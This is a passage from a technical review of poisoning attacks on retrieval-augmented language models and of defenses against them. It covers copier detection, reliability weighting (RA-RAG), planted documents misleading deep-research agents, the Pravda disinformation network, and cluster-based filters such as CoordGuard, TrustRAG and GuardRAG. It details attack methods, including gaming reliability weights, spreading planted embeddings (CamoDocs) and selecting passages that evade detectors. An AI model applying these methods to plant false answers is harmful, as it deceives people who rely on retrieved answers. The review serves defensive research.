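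Dong and colleagues also measured how many colluding sources an attacker would need to change an answer. They started with 25 simulated sources, five of them independent, and added one false source and a growing number of copiers. When the copiers copied everything, 1,000 of them could not change a single answer. When they copied 80% of the answers and picked the rest at random, about 500 were needed. When they copied half, six were enough, because they looked independent. If the original false source was accurate on everything else and the others copied 80% of its answers, four were enough. Changing five answers this way took more than 700.

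Discounting copiers works well where sources overlap a great deal and nobody is trying to evade the method. On listings from 877 online bookstores, a majority vote found the correct authors for 71 of 100 books. Discounting copiers raised this to 83, and the best version of the method, which also estimated each store's accuracy, reached 89.

### The same reports with different histories

*Integrating Conflicting Data* depends on sources with a long record. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, asks what a system can infer from the reports alone. The paper calls a new report Z an epistemic Sybil relative to the reports R already received if

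$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0,$$

meaning that once R is known, Z adds no information about the unknown fact Θ. The definition ignores wording, site and author.

The theorem starts from a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely, and two reports that are each right with probability p. Both reports say yes. The correct probability of yes is p if the second report is an exact copy of the first, and p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) if their errors are independent. When p is 0.7, these are 70% and 84.5%. A rule that receives only the two reports and p must give the same output in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong by at least half the difference, about 7 percentage points.

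Copying doesn't change the best answer when there are only two reports and they agree, but it can when reports conflict. Suppose five pages give 1947 and four give 1932, each page is right 70% of the time, and these are the only possible years. If all nine are independent, 1947 is 70% likely. If the five are copies of one page and the four are independent, 1932 is 93% likely. The best answer depends on which pages were copied, and the passages don't contain that information.

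Bara notes that, despite the theorem, similarity can still be evidence of a common origin, though it is not a test that works in every case. The theorem also does not rule out the approach of Dong and colleagues, which adds assumptions about how sources behave and compares them on many questions. Their method requires more than one possible false answer, because two wrong sources always make the same mistake on a yes-or-no question.

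Bara tested the consequences with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue and reported the total. The experiment combined these reports into an estimate with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. When the combining rule treated every report as independent, the interval contained the true value 94% of the time with one report and 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With a rule that accounted for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85% and 94%.

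With the number of reports fixed at 16, increasing the number of separate memos from one to 16 improved the naive rule from 40% to 93%, matching the informed rule, so the number of reports did no harm in itself.

Reports on one memo were still worth slightly more than a single report, because repeated readings reduce careless errors. In Bara's model, m reports from one origin are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

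independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The fitted values in the paper imply a ρ of about 0.81, partly because the same model made similar mistakes each time. Thirty-two reports were therefore worth about 1.2.

A final experiment tested whether a filter that groups reports by text similarity could determine how many memos four reports were based on. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the style of the text changed, but by only 0.04 when the number of memos rose from one to four. No similarity threshold kept both kinds of error below 85%.

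This result is weaker evidence than it looks. To separate style from origin, the experiment replaced each report's explanation with a template that used nothing from the report, so the text contained almost no clues to its origin. Bara calls the design a deliberately artificial stress test that does not show how often real text misleads such filters. All the experiments also used one small model and one kind of invented document.

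### Weighting sites by their record

If a system cannot tell which sites are independent, it can at least favour those that have been right before. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built such a system, RA-RAG. It retrieves passages separately from each source, gets one answer per source, and adds up weighted votes for answers with the same meaning. No person checks the facts. The weights come from agreement:

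1. Give every source a weight of 1 and prepare a set of fact-checking questions.
2. For each question, take the answer with the largest total weight as correct.
3. Set each source's reliability ŵ to the share of its answers that match, ignoring questions it did not answer.
4. Set its weight to Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

For each question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four that contain relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to fewer than nine, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

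In one experiment with nine simulated sources, reliable sources gave correct information 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10% of the time. An unweighted vote across sources deteriorated once more than four were adversarial, but RA-RAG deteriorated much less. On real claims, RA-RAG's estimates of source reliability were close to those based on fact-checkers' verdicts. It estimated 0.18 for one politician, against 0.17 from the verdicts, and 0.66 for a social media account that posts breaking news, against 0.74.

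These tests give each source its own reliability and do not model several sources controlled by one party. Suppose that five of the nine sources belong to one attacker and give the same false answer to every fact-checking question. In the first round, they win every vote by at least five to four, so their reliability becomes 1 and their weight 8. The honest sources never match the winning answer, so their reliability becomes 0 and their weight −1. These weights stay the same in later rounds, so an honest source's support counts against an answer.

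An attacker needs only two sites, instead of the five needed under one vote per site, if the planted sites copy correct answers to the checking questions and lie only about the bridge. These sites earn a reliability of 1 and a weight of 8, while honest sites that are right 80% of the time get a weight of 6.2. RA-RAG also consults the planted sites first. With one planted site and three honest ones that give 1932, 1932 wins by 18.6 to 8. With two of each, the planted answer, 1947, wins by 16 to 12.4.

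Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a reliable source might suddenly publish many falsehoods after someone hacks its account. They suggest continuously updating the reliability estimates, but this would not help against a site that publishes falsehoods about only one bridge. Dong and colleagues had already found that when sources copy each other, weighting votes by accuracy can give worse results than an unweighted vote. This happened in their largest simulations unless the system also detected copying.

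### One false conclusion under many names

Deep-research agents search the web many times for one task and write a long report from what they find. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents respond when apparently different sources support the same false conclusion. For each of 100 research tasks, DeepSeek-V4 Pro proposed a false conclusion, which the researchers checked by hand. The model then wrote supporting documents in four styles (academic paper, news article, blog and social media post), attributing them to five institutions at each of three levels of authority (high, medium and low). Of these documents, 5,933 passed checks.

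The researchers placed documents in the pool that the agents searched, without publishing them online. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. The measure was the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own. It was 0% without planted documents. With high-authority, paper-style documents, it averaged as follows:

| Planted documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
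|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that endorsed the false conclusion | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

Extra documents had little effect on these agents, so limiting each institution to one document would not have helped them much. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial system, responded more to repetition. It endorsed the conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, and adding more than three had no effect.

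The apparent source mattered more. Three documents persuaded the six open-source configurations an average of 61.0% of the time when attributed to high-authority institutions, 57.7% for medium-authority ones and 46.2% for low-authority ones. Papers persuaded them more often than blogs (53.0%), news articles (44.0%) or posts (37.5%). Gemini's rate for low-authority institutions was much lower, at 8%. An attacker can easily exploit these differences, because a document can claim any institution and imitate any style. Checking whether the named institution published the document would remove the advantage.

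The experiment did not mix styles and authority levels within one campaign, so it does not show whether variety adds to the effect. The agents also did not vote. Some of the false conclusions claim that a nonexistent method or event is real. Genuine pages rarely deny such claims, so a vote by source might include few opposing votes.

Asking the agents to check their sources helped only partly. Telling DeerFlow to support important claims with primary sources or independent, reliable evidence lowered the rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered the rate to 20–58%, but this agent searched the same contaminated pool.

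### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper, already spreads the same claims over many domains by republishing material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the disinformation monitor NewsGuard counted 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. Nukta quotes NewsGuard's figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024, or about 24,000 per site if the network had 150 sites all year. A defense that gives each domain one vote would give the network up to 150 votes.

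NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread (Techdirt). The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time, and seven of them cited the network's articles as sources (Daily Declaration, 2025). The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the network may exist partly to influence language models, a practice the group calls "LLM grooming".

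A later academic audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much less disinformation. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, records no reference to the network for one of NewsGuard's questions, whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected that claim.

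The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose stories the network was known to have spread, which raises the chance of a hit, while Alyukov and colleagues used a small set of prompts. If each prompt ran once per chatbot and city, 5% is about five answers out of 104. Both audits date from 2025, so they covered older chatbots than those in use now, and neither tested a voting defense.

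Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they did find to data voids, topics that few credible sources cover. Lawfare describes the same mechanism, in which many fringe outlets repeat a false story until search results contain little else. On such a topic, a single planted passage can win a vote unopposed. The attacker then doesn't need the other 149 sites, and a cap per site or even per owner doesn't stop the attack. The extra domains help the attacker only on questions that genuine pages also answer.

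### Ownership, dates and citation chains

Information about whether the sources are independent would have to come from outside the passages, for example from provenance data, which records where a passage came from and what it drew on. If an operator knew that the five sites giving 1947 had one owner, it could give them one vote, and 1932 would win by four to one. An operator can also give the Pravda domains a single vote once investigators have published a list of them.

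Registration dates could help before anyone has identified the owner, since it is suspicious when five sites registered in the same week agree about an old bridge. An attacker can avoid this by buying older domains, and owners can use privacy services to conceal their identities. Citation chains would show that several reports rest on one document. But Dong and colleagues point out that many web sources copy without attribution, and an attacker can leave out the link.

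According to Bara, such records can show that two reports share an origin, but they cannot prove that two reports are independent, because a common source may be missing from the record. A shared origin also doesn't determine how much the system should discount the reports. In Bara's experiments, the rule with the correct origins stayed much closer to its stated 95% than the naive rule, but the researcher supplied those origins. No one appears to have published a test of ownership records, registration dates or citation chains as part of a voting defense for RAG.

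Counting votes by origin can also hurt the correct answer. Suppose the four remaining pages that give 1932 all took the date from the city's website. One vote per origin then gives 1932, 1947 and 1931 one vote each, even if every record is accurate. Partial weights such as Bara's m_eff would keep 1932 slightly ahead of an attacker whose pages the system treats as exact copies, but an attacker who conceals the common origin of the five planted sites would still get five full votes. Any rule that rewards independence gives publishers a reason to hide what they share, and Bara leaves open how to design a system that makes honest disclosure worthwhile.

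## Detecting and removing the coordinated group

An operator who can't find out who owns a website can still examine the text of the retrieved passages. Planted passages need to match the question and support the same false answer, and both requirements tend to make their embeddings similar. Several defenses look for such a tight group and delete it before the reader answers, whereas ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel keep the largest agreeing group.

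These defenses don't need an honest majority, since a group of three planted passages in a top-5 list is as easy to detect as a group of two. But they treat agreement between passages as a sign of an attack, and genuine passages also agree with each other. A duplicate filter that mistakenly merges honest passages still keeps one of them, while a group detector that mistakenly flags them deletes them all.

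### How CoordGuard finds a group

CoordGuard, the defense that Li and colleagues propose, checks the top-k for each question before the reader receives it. It needs no examples of planted text and makes no extra calls to the reader. It works as follows:

1. Compute embeddings of the question and the passages with any embedding model, which can differ from the retriever's. Let sᵢ be the similarity of passage i to the question, and Sᵢⱼ the similarity between passages i and j.
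2. Multiply the similarity of each pair by the relevance of its less relevant member, so that a tight group about another subject gets little weight.
3. Subtract the median of these pair values and divide by their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from that median.
4. Link two passages if the result is above 1. Passages connected by links, directly or through others, form a group. Ignore single passages.
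5. Score each group by its density, relevance and size.
6. Remove the group with the highest score, either always or only when the score exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$W_{ij} = S_{ij}\,\min(s_i, s_j), \qquad Z_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij} - \mathrm{median}(W)}{\mathrm{MAD}(W)},$$

and the score of a group C is

$$\Phi(C) = D \times R \times \log(1 + |C|),$$

where D is the average similarity between its members, R their average similarity to the question and |C| their number.

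Suppose the top five passages for the bridge question are three planted ones that give 1947 and two genuine ones that give 1932. The planted passages have similarities to the question of 0.86 to 0.90, and the genuine ones have similarities of 0.80 and 0.85. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

| | Both planted | One of each | Both genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the pair (S) | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.86 |
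| Weighted by relevance (W) | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.72 | 0.69 |
| After normalization (Z) | 1.5 to 2.1 | −1.1 to 0.1 | −0.4 |

Only the planted passages have links, so they form the only group. Its score is 0.94 × 0.88 × log 4, or about 1.15. If CoordGuard removes the group, the reader receives the two remaining passages, which both give 1932. Without the removal, a majority vote would have returned 1947 by three to two.

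CoordGuard normalizes pair values relative to each list. By definition, half of the values lie at least one MAD from the median, so in a typical list about a quarter lie that far above it. CoordGuard therefore finds a group in almost every list, attacked or not. In the main experiment, constant removal acted on 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones, and removed about half of the five passages on average. Only the score in step 5 depends on how tight a group is in absolute terms.

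### Constant removal and the threshold

Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard in their occupancy experiment on Natural Questions, again measuring attack success among exposed cases. With constant removal and e5 embeddings, attack success fell from 57.6% to 16.7%, but accuracy without an attack also fell, from 32.8% to 19.2%. The reader answered 15.5% of the questions correctly with no documents, so constant removal lost most of the accuracy gained from retrieval.

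The operator sets the threshold using only questions whose retrieved passages are known to be unpoisoned. They compute the top score for each question and pick a value that only a chosen share of these scores exceed. The table shows the results with Contriever embeddings.

| When CoordGuard removes the top group | Correct, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Always | 25.4% | 21.1% |
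| Lowest threshold that keeps clean accuracy at 30% or more | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| Score in the top 20% of clean scores | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Score in the top 10% of clean scores | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Score in the top 5% of clean scores | 33.0% | 44.4% |

The 20% setting had no statistically significant cost in clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded on a third of exposed questions.

A second version of the threshold controls the false-alarm rate directly. With n clean calibration questions, it computes

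$$p(q) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : A_j \ge A(q)\}}{n + 1},$$

where A(q) is the top score for the new question and the Aⱼ are the calibration scores. CoordGuard removes the group if p is at most α. With n = 500 and α = 0.10, at most 49 calibration questions may score as high as the new one. This setting acted on 51% of attacked questions and about 10% of clean ones, with 32.5% attack success and 30.8% clean accuracy. If one question in a thousand were under attack, about 200 removals would therefore hit clean lists for each one that hit an attacked list. The operator can't treat a removal as evidence of an attack.

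Removing the group also doesn't necessarily produce the right answer. On questions where the attack had succeeded against the undefended system, constant removal led to the correct answer 21.0% of the time, the planted answer 12.2%, a refusal 6.0% and some other wrong answer 60.8%. Refilling the empty places with relevant passages from lower ranks raised correct answers to 40.2%. That test favoured the defense, because the index used for refills never contained the planted passages. When the researchers forced the deleted group into the refill source, attack success rose to 75.9%.

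Group removal works worst against a single planted passage, the case that voting handles best. With the question and genuine evidence held fixed, the attack succeeded 21.3% of the time with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. Li and colleagues explain that a lone planted passage joins no group. But the undefended rate was 48.4%, so some lone passages probably did link to a genuine one, and CoordGuard removed both.

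An operator might combine the two approaches, but their errors could overlap, as they did for the layers of *TriShieldRAG*, which all depended on the same documents.

Constant removal also reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% on HotpotQA, from 36.3% to 15.8% on MS MARCO, and from 52.8% to 14.5% on Natural Questions with the newer reader Qwen3.5-9B. When the planted passages had to pass the keyword search first, attack success fell from 51.3% to 17.8%.

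### Removing the same number of passages in other ways

Deleting half of the passages might hurt an attack whichever ones go. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the same number of passages from each list under other rules:

| Rule for choosing the passages | Attack success | All planted passages removed | Correct, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoordGuard's score | 13.8% | 83.0% | 19.2% |
| Group most relevant to the question | 12.8% | 84.7% | 17.9% |
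| Largest group | 14.4% | 82.0% | 19.1% |
| Densest group | 15.6% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Random passages | 46.9% | 20.7% | 24.6% |
| Least relevant passages | 57.1% | 1.9% | 32.9% |

The protection comes from targeting the linked group, and the choice of score matters little. Removing passages at random barely helped, and removing the least relevant ones did nothing because planted passages are designed to be highly relevant.

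In the last column, CoordGuard also reduced clean accuracy more than randomly removing the same number of passages did. The group it picks from a clean list contains a disproportionate share of the useful evidence.

### Five honest pages

Li and colleagues call this problem benign co-relevance: genuine passages resemble one another and the question because they report the same fact. Suppose nobody has attacked the bridge question. Five of the top ten passages are separate newspaper articles about the opening ceremony, all giving 1932. The other five describe the bridge's tolls, repairs and engineering without giving a date. The articles have an average similarity of 0.90 to one another and 0.87 to the question, and the links join exactly those five. Their score is

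$$0.90 \times 0.87 \times \log 6 \approx 1.40.$$

CoordGuard removes all five, leaving the reader with five undated passages and whatever year it remembers from training.

A threshold might not protect the honest articles. Three identical planted passages that matched the question perfectly would score log 4, or about 1.39, so any threshold low enough to catch them would also remove the honest articles. If both groups were in the same list, CoordGuard would remove the five honest articles and keep the planted passages, because it deletes only the highest-scoring group. This follows from the formula and assumes a question on which many pages agree. Natural Questions rarely has that many agreeing pages, and with three planted passages in a top-10 list, constant removal still held attack success to 20.4%.

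On that dataset, in 80% of the cases where CoordGuard turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the correct answer appeared in only one source, and the passages from that source formed the group it removed. Near-duplicates explained only 1% of the cases, so deleting duplicates first would have helped little. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from different articles, constant removal lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points.

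Li and colleagues measured how well the score separates attacked lists from clean ones and found an AUC of 0.657 to 0.740 across seven embedding models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Adding further statistics about the group raised the AUC by at most 0.015. This limit applies to their protocol and is not a mathematical ceiling, but it explains why the threshold misses so many attacks.

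### Attacks that adapt to CoordGuard

Li and colleagues also changed the attack in several ways. The tests used different samples, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Change to the planted passages | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, constant removal |
|---|---|---|
| Less coordinated wording | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Candidates chosen for a low CoordGuard score | 58.8% | 21.9% |
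| Candidates chosen for a low score and for misleading the reader | 74% | 22.5% |
| Same false answer, different supporting evidence | 67.8% | 14.4% |

The attack was strongest against the undefended reader when each passage gave its own invented evidence, but this less coordinated wording did not help it escape detection. The passages still mentioned the same subject and matched the question, so a group formed in 94.5% of cases.

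Choosing low-scoring candidates reduced the average score only from 0.86 to 0.81. This had little effect at the 20% threshold, but at the strictest threshold, the top 5%, CoordGuard acted on 13% of attacked questions instead of 33%, and attack success rose to 50.5%.

Nobody has yet optimized planted text against the complete pipeline of retriever, detector and reader. Li and colleagues leave this end-to-end attack and tests on larger readers to future work. The attacks tested above only select from passages that a model has already written, which is a weaker approach than rewriting each passage in response to the defense.

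### Other signals of a planted group

*TrustRAG* (2025) splits the retrieved passages into two clusters by embedding and treats a dense cluster as suspicious. To avoid deleting genuine passages when only one is planted, it also compares the wording within a cluster using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words two texts share. A second stage compares the remaining passages with the language model's own knowledge. In the CoordGuard experiment on Natural Questions, the clustering stage alone gave 31.3% attack success and 29.9% clean accuracy. Adding the second stage lowered attack success to 27.0% and clean accuracy to 21.7%.

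TrustRAG's clustering fails when all the useful documents concern the same event. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional news that a model cannot have memorized. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% the model scored without documents. Accuracy was at most 12.6% at ten other similarity thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. The model could answer 37.2% of those questions from memory, which may hide some of the damage from removing documents.

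*GRADA* (2025) uses similarity in the opposite way. It builds a graph of similarity between documents and moves those that resemble many others up the ranking. This assumes that planted documents are isolated, and in its tests their average similarity to genuine documents was only 0.35. In a flood, however, planted passages also raise one another's rank. When Li and colleagues reran GRADA on one sample, attack success was 24.5% with no weight on relevance to the question and 35.2% with a weight of 1, compared with 15.3% for CoordGuard. Both GRADA rates are far below the undefended rate, perhaps because three planted passages are too few to raise one another's rank much. GHP, a 2026 method that Li and colleagues cite but did not rerun, strengthens this kind of reranking against planted text that closely matches the question.

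*SeCon-RAG* (2025) removes documents that lie too close to the centre of a cluster. Li and colleagues measured 40.7% attack success against it, but the version they describe keeps the more self-consistent of two clusters, which in a flooding attack is the planted one. Their result may therefore be a poor measure of the published filter. BiRD, another 2026 defense, checks whether rankings made in two directions agree. It came closest to CoordGuard in the rerun, with 18.2% attack success and 22.2% clean accuracy. At a clean accuracy of about 30%, its attack success was 47.9%, compared with 27–30% for CoordGuard's threshold.

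*CleanBase* (2026) looks for tight groups of documents in the whole collection before anyone asks a question. The scan can find planted documents even if the retriever would return only two of them. It can't cover text that bypasses the collection, such as a page fetched live from the web. The collection also contains many legitimate groups, such as the copied wire stories that Metales and colleagues counted.

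### GuardRAG and its minimum of three

*GuardRAG* retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and then looks for clusters. To set the distance limit for clustering, it finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances. The limit is the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive distances. If the limit exceeds 0.702, a cap taken from clean data, GuardRAG forms no clusters. Otherwise it scores every cluster of at least three passages by relevance, size and compactness, and removes the highest-scoring cluster.

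In 896 of the 900 cases tested, the planted passages were on average closer to one another than to the genuine ones, and in 862 they all fell into one cluster. For PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions, the average distances correspond to a similarity of roughly 0.93 between planted passages and 0.77 between genuine ones.

In the comparison with voting defenses, every system received the same ten candidate passages, three or five of them planted using PoisonedRAG. The questions were 100 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The table shows attack success averaged over the three datasets, counting all attacked questions.

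| Reader and planted passages | No defense | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 3 of 10 | 25% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, 5 of 10 | 31% | 33% | 41% | 3% |
| Llama-2-13B, 3 of 10 | 71% | 28% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama-2-13B, 5 of 10 | 81% | 70% | 40% | 5% |

The planted passages never formed a majority, but with five of them and GPT-4o as the reader, both voting defenses did worse than no defense. GuardRAG's accuracy under that attack was 84–88%. With GPT-5 as the reader and five planted passages, attack success was 0–13% across three attacks on the same question sets.

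Every row has at least three planted passages, the smallest cluster that GuardRAG can remove. Two planted passages fall below that limit by design, and the paper acknowledges that small numbers weaken the signal. Under RobustRAG's default settings, two planted passages are enough to put a false answer into the final prompt. Two passages might therefore get past both defenses, though nobody has tested this.

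One of the paper's examples nearly produces the other kind of error. The question is which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages name Montgomery County, four genuine ones name Lehigh County, and the tenth is an apartment listing. The largest gap in the sorted distances runs from 0.572 to 0.822, so the limit is 0.697, just under the cap. At that limit, all nine passages about the county form one cluster, and GuardRAG removes them. The reader still answered Lehigh County, presumably from memory, since only the apartment listing remained. With a slightly larger gap, the limit would have exceeded the cap, and the reader would have received all five planted passages.

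Two adaptive attacks on GuardRAG were tested on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B. The first split the five planted passages into two groups with different content, but GuardRAG still removed 99% of them, and attack success fell from 76% to 6%. In the stronger attack, the attacker generated 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the defense to choose the five that clustered least. GuardRAG removed 72% of these, attack success was 23%, and accuracy fell to 64%.

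The table compares the group detectors by signal. The entries for CleanBase and GHP rest on short descriptions, and their failure points are inferences.

| Defense | What it looks for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| CoordGuard | A linked group that is dense, relevant and large | One planted passage, or honest passages that agree |
| TrustRAG | A dense cluster, then conflict with the model's memory | All the documents concern one event, or the planted ones are spread out |
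| GRADA | Passages that few others resemble | Planted passages that support one another |
| GHP | The same, adjusted for planted text that matches the question | Possibly planted text that resembles genuine passages |
| CleanBase | Tight groups anywhere in the collection | Text outside the collection, or honest copies |
| GuardRAG | A compact, relevant cluster of three or more | Two planted passages, or genuine and planted passages in one cluster |

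### Camouflaged documents

Jung and colleagues designed an attack, CamoDocs, to defeat filters of this kind. PoisonedRAG copies the question into each planted document, which pulls the documents' embeddings towards one point, so CamoDocs leaves the question out. Each planted document combines harmless text on the topic with text that supports the false answer, and the attack alters words in the harmless part to push the documents' embeddings apart. The attacker has no access to the victim's models and uses a different embedding model for this step.

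The experiments used ten planted documents per question, and the retriever returned the top five. The table gives attack success on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, as judged by a language model that agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample.

| Defense | PoisonedRAG, GPT-5.4-mini | CamoDocs, GPT-5.4-mini | CamoDocs, Claude Haiku 4.5 | CamoDocs, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that contain the question | 9% | 76% | 72% | 75% |
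| Majority vote over separate answers | 60% | 69% | 64% | 59% |
| RobustRAG, keyword counting | 52% | 61% | 56% | 53% |
| Remove outliers (isolation forest) | 62% | 76% | 72% | 76% |
| Language model as a filter | 63% | 70% | 68% | 71% |
| Reranker | 61% | 57% | 45% | 62% |
| TrustRAG | 6% | 24% | 8% | 29% |

Voting failed because planted documents usually filled more than half of the list, as they did for PoisonedRAG. The filter for copied questions stopped PoisonedRAG but not CamoDocs. TrustRAG, the only defense tested that looks for a group, remained the strongest, but with Llama-3.1-8B, attack success against it rose from 8% for PoisonedRAG to 29% for CamoDocs. In tests that added one part of the attack at a time, spreading the embeddings accounted for 17 percentage points of this increase. A TrustRAG variant that used DBSCAN clustering did worse, with 37–39% attack success, because the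 planted documents were too scattered to form tight clusters.

The words altered for the disguise make the text read strangely, even after a step that prefers fluent replacements. Averaged over the seven defenses with Llama-3.1-8B, CamoDocs succeeded more often than the undisguised PoisonedRAG attack on HotpotQA (61% of questions versus 44%), but less often on Natural Questions (32% versus 42%) and MS MARCO (25% versus 43%).

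*CamoDocs* does not test CoordGuard or GuardRAG, and neither of those papers tests CamoDocs. CoordGuard might be harder to evade than TrustRAG because it links passages whose similarity stands out from the rest of the list, without requiring a fixed minimum similarity. But CamoDocs also moves documents away from the question, which lowers the weights in step 2.

### How much room the attacker has

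Planted passages have to stay close to the question and agree on the false answer. These similarities make it harder for them to differ enough to get past a group detector.

Jung and colleagues prove a simple relation between closeness to the question and spread. Let x₁ to x_β be the embeddings of the planted documents, c their average and q the embedding of the question. Then

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \lVert x_j - q \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \lVert x_j - c \rVert^2 + \lVert c - q \rVert^2.$$

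The left side measures how far the documents are from the question, and the first term on the right measures how spread out they are. The spread can therefore never exceed the distance from the question, so an attacker who keeps increasing the spread must eventually accept lower rankings. If three embeddings of length 1 each have a similarity of 0.9 to the question, their average similarity to one another must be at least 0.70. If the similarity to the question is 0.8, the minimum is 0.40.

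These minimums apply equally to honest passages, so they don't force planted ones to stand out. An attacker only has to spread the planted passages as widely as genuine passages of the same relevance usually are. Planted passages can also count as votes for the same answer without having similar embeddings, because the reader only has to draw 1947 from each one. The date takes up few words, so the rest of a passage can cover tolls, engineering or the opening ceremony.

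However, hiding made CamoDocs less effective against voting. Adding the question back to the start of each document raised attack success against a majority vote with Llama-3.1-8B from 22% to 49% on Natural Questions and from 20% to 56% on MS MARCO, but the filter for copied questions then caught most of the documents. On HotpotQA, adding the question made almost no difference to the vote, so the attacker could hide there with little loss of attack success.

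The adaptive tests of the other detectors also suggest that attackers have some room to evade detection without losing their effect on the reader. The strongest attacker tested against GuardRAG got at least three planted passages into the top ten on 93% of questions and misled the undefended reader about as often as before (77% against 76%). GuardRAG's removal rate for planted passages fell to 72%. The low-scoring candidates in CoordGuard's test also lost almost none of their effect on the undefended reader, although they gained less against the defense.

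Planted passages must agree enough to win the aggregation but differ enough to avoid detection, and none of these papers measures the full range between the two. That would require varying in steps how much the passages differ and recording, at each step, how many reach the top-k, how many yield the false answer in isolation and how many each detector removes. The published tests cover only a few points in this range, each for one attack and one set of defenses, and mostly with small reader models.
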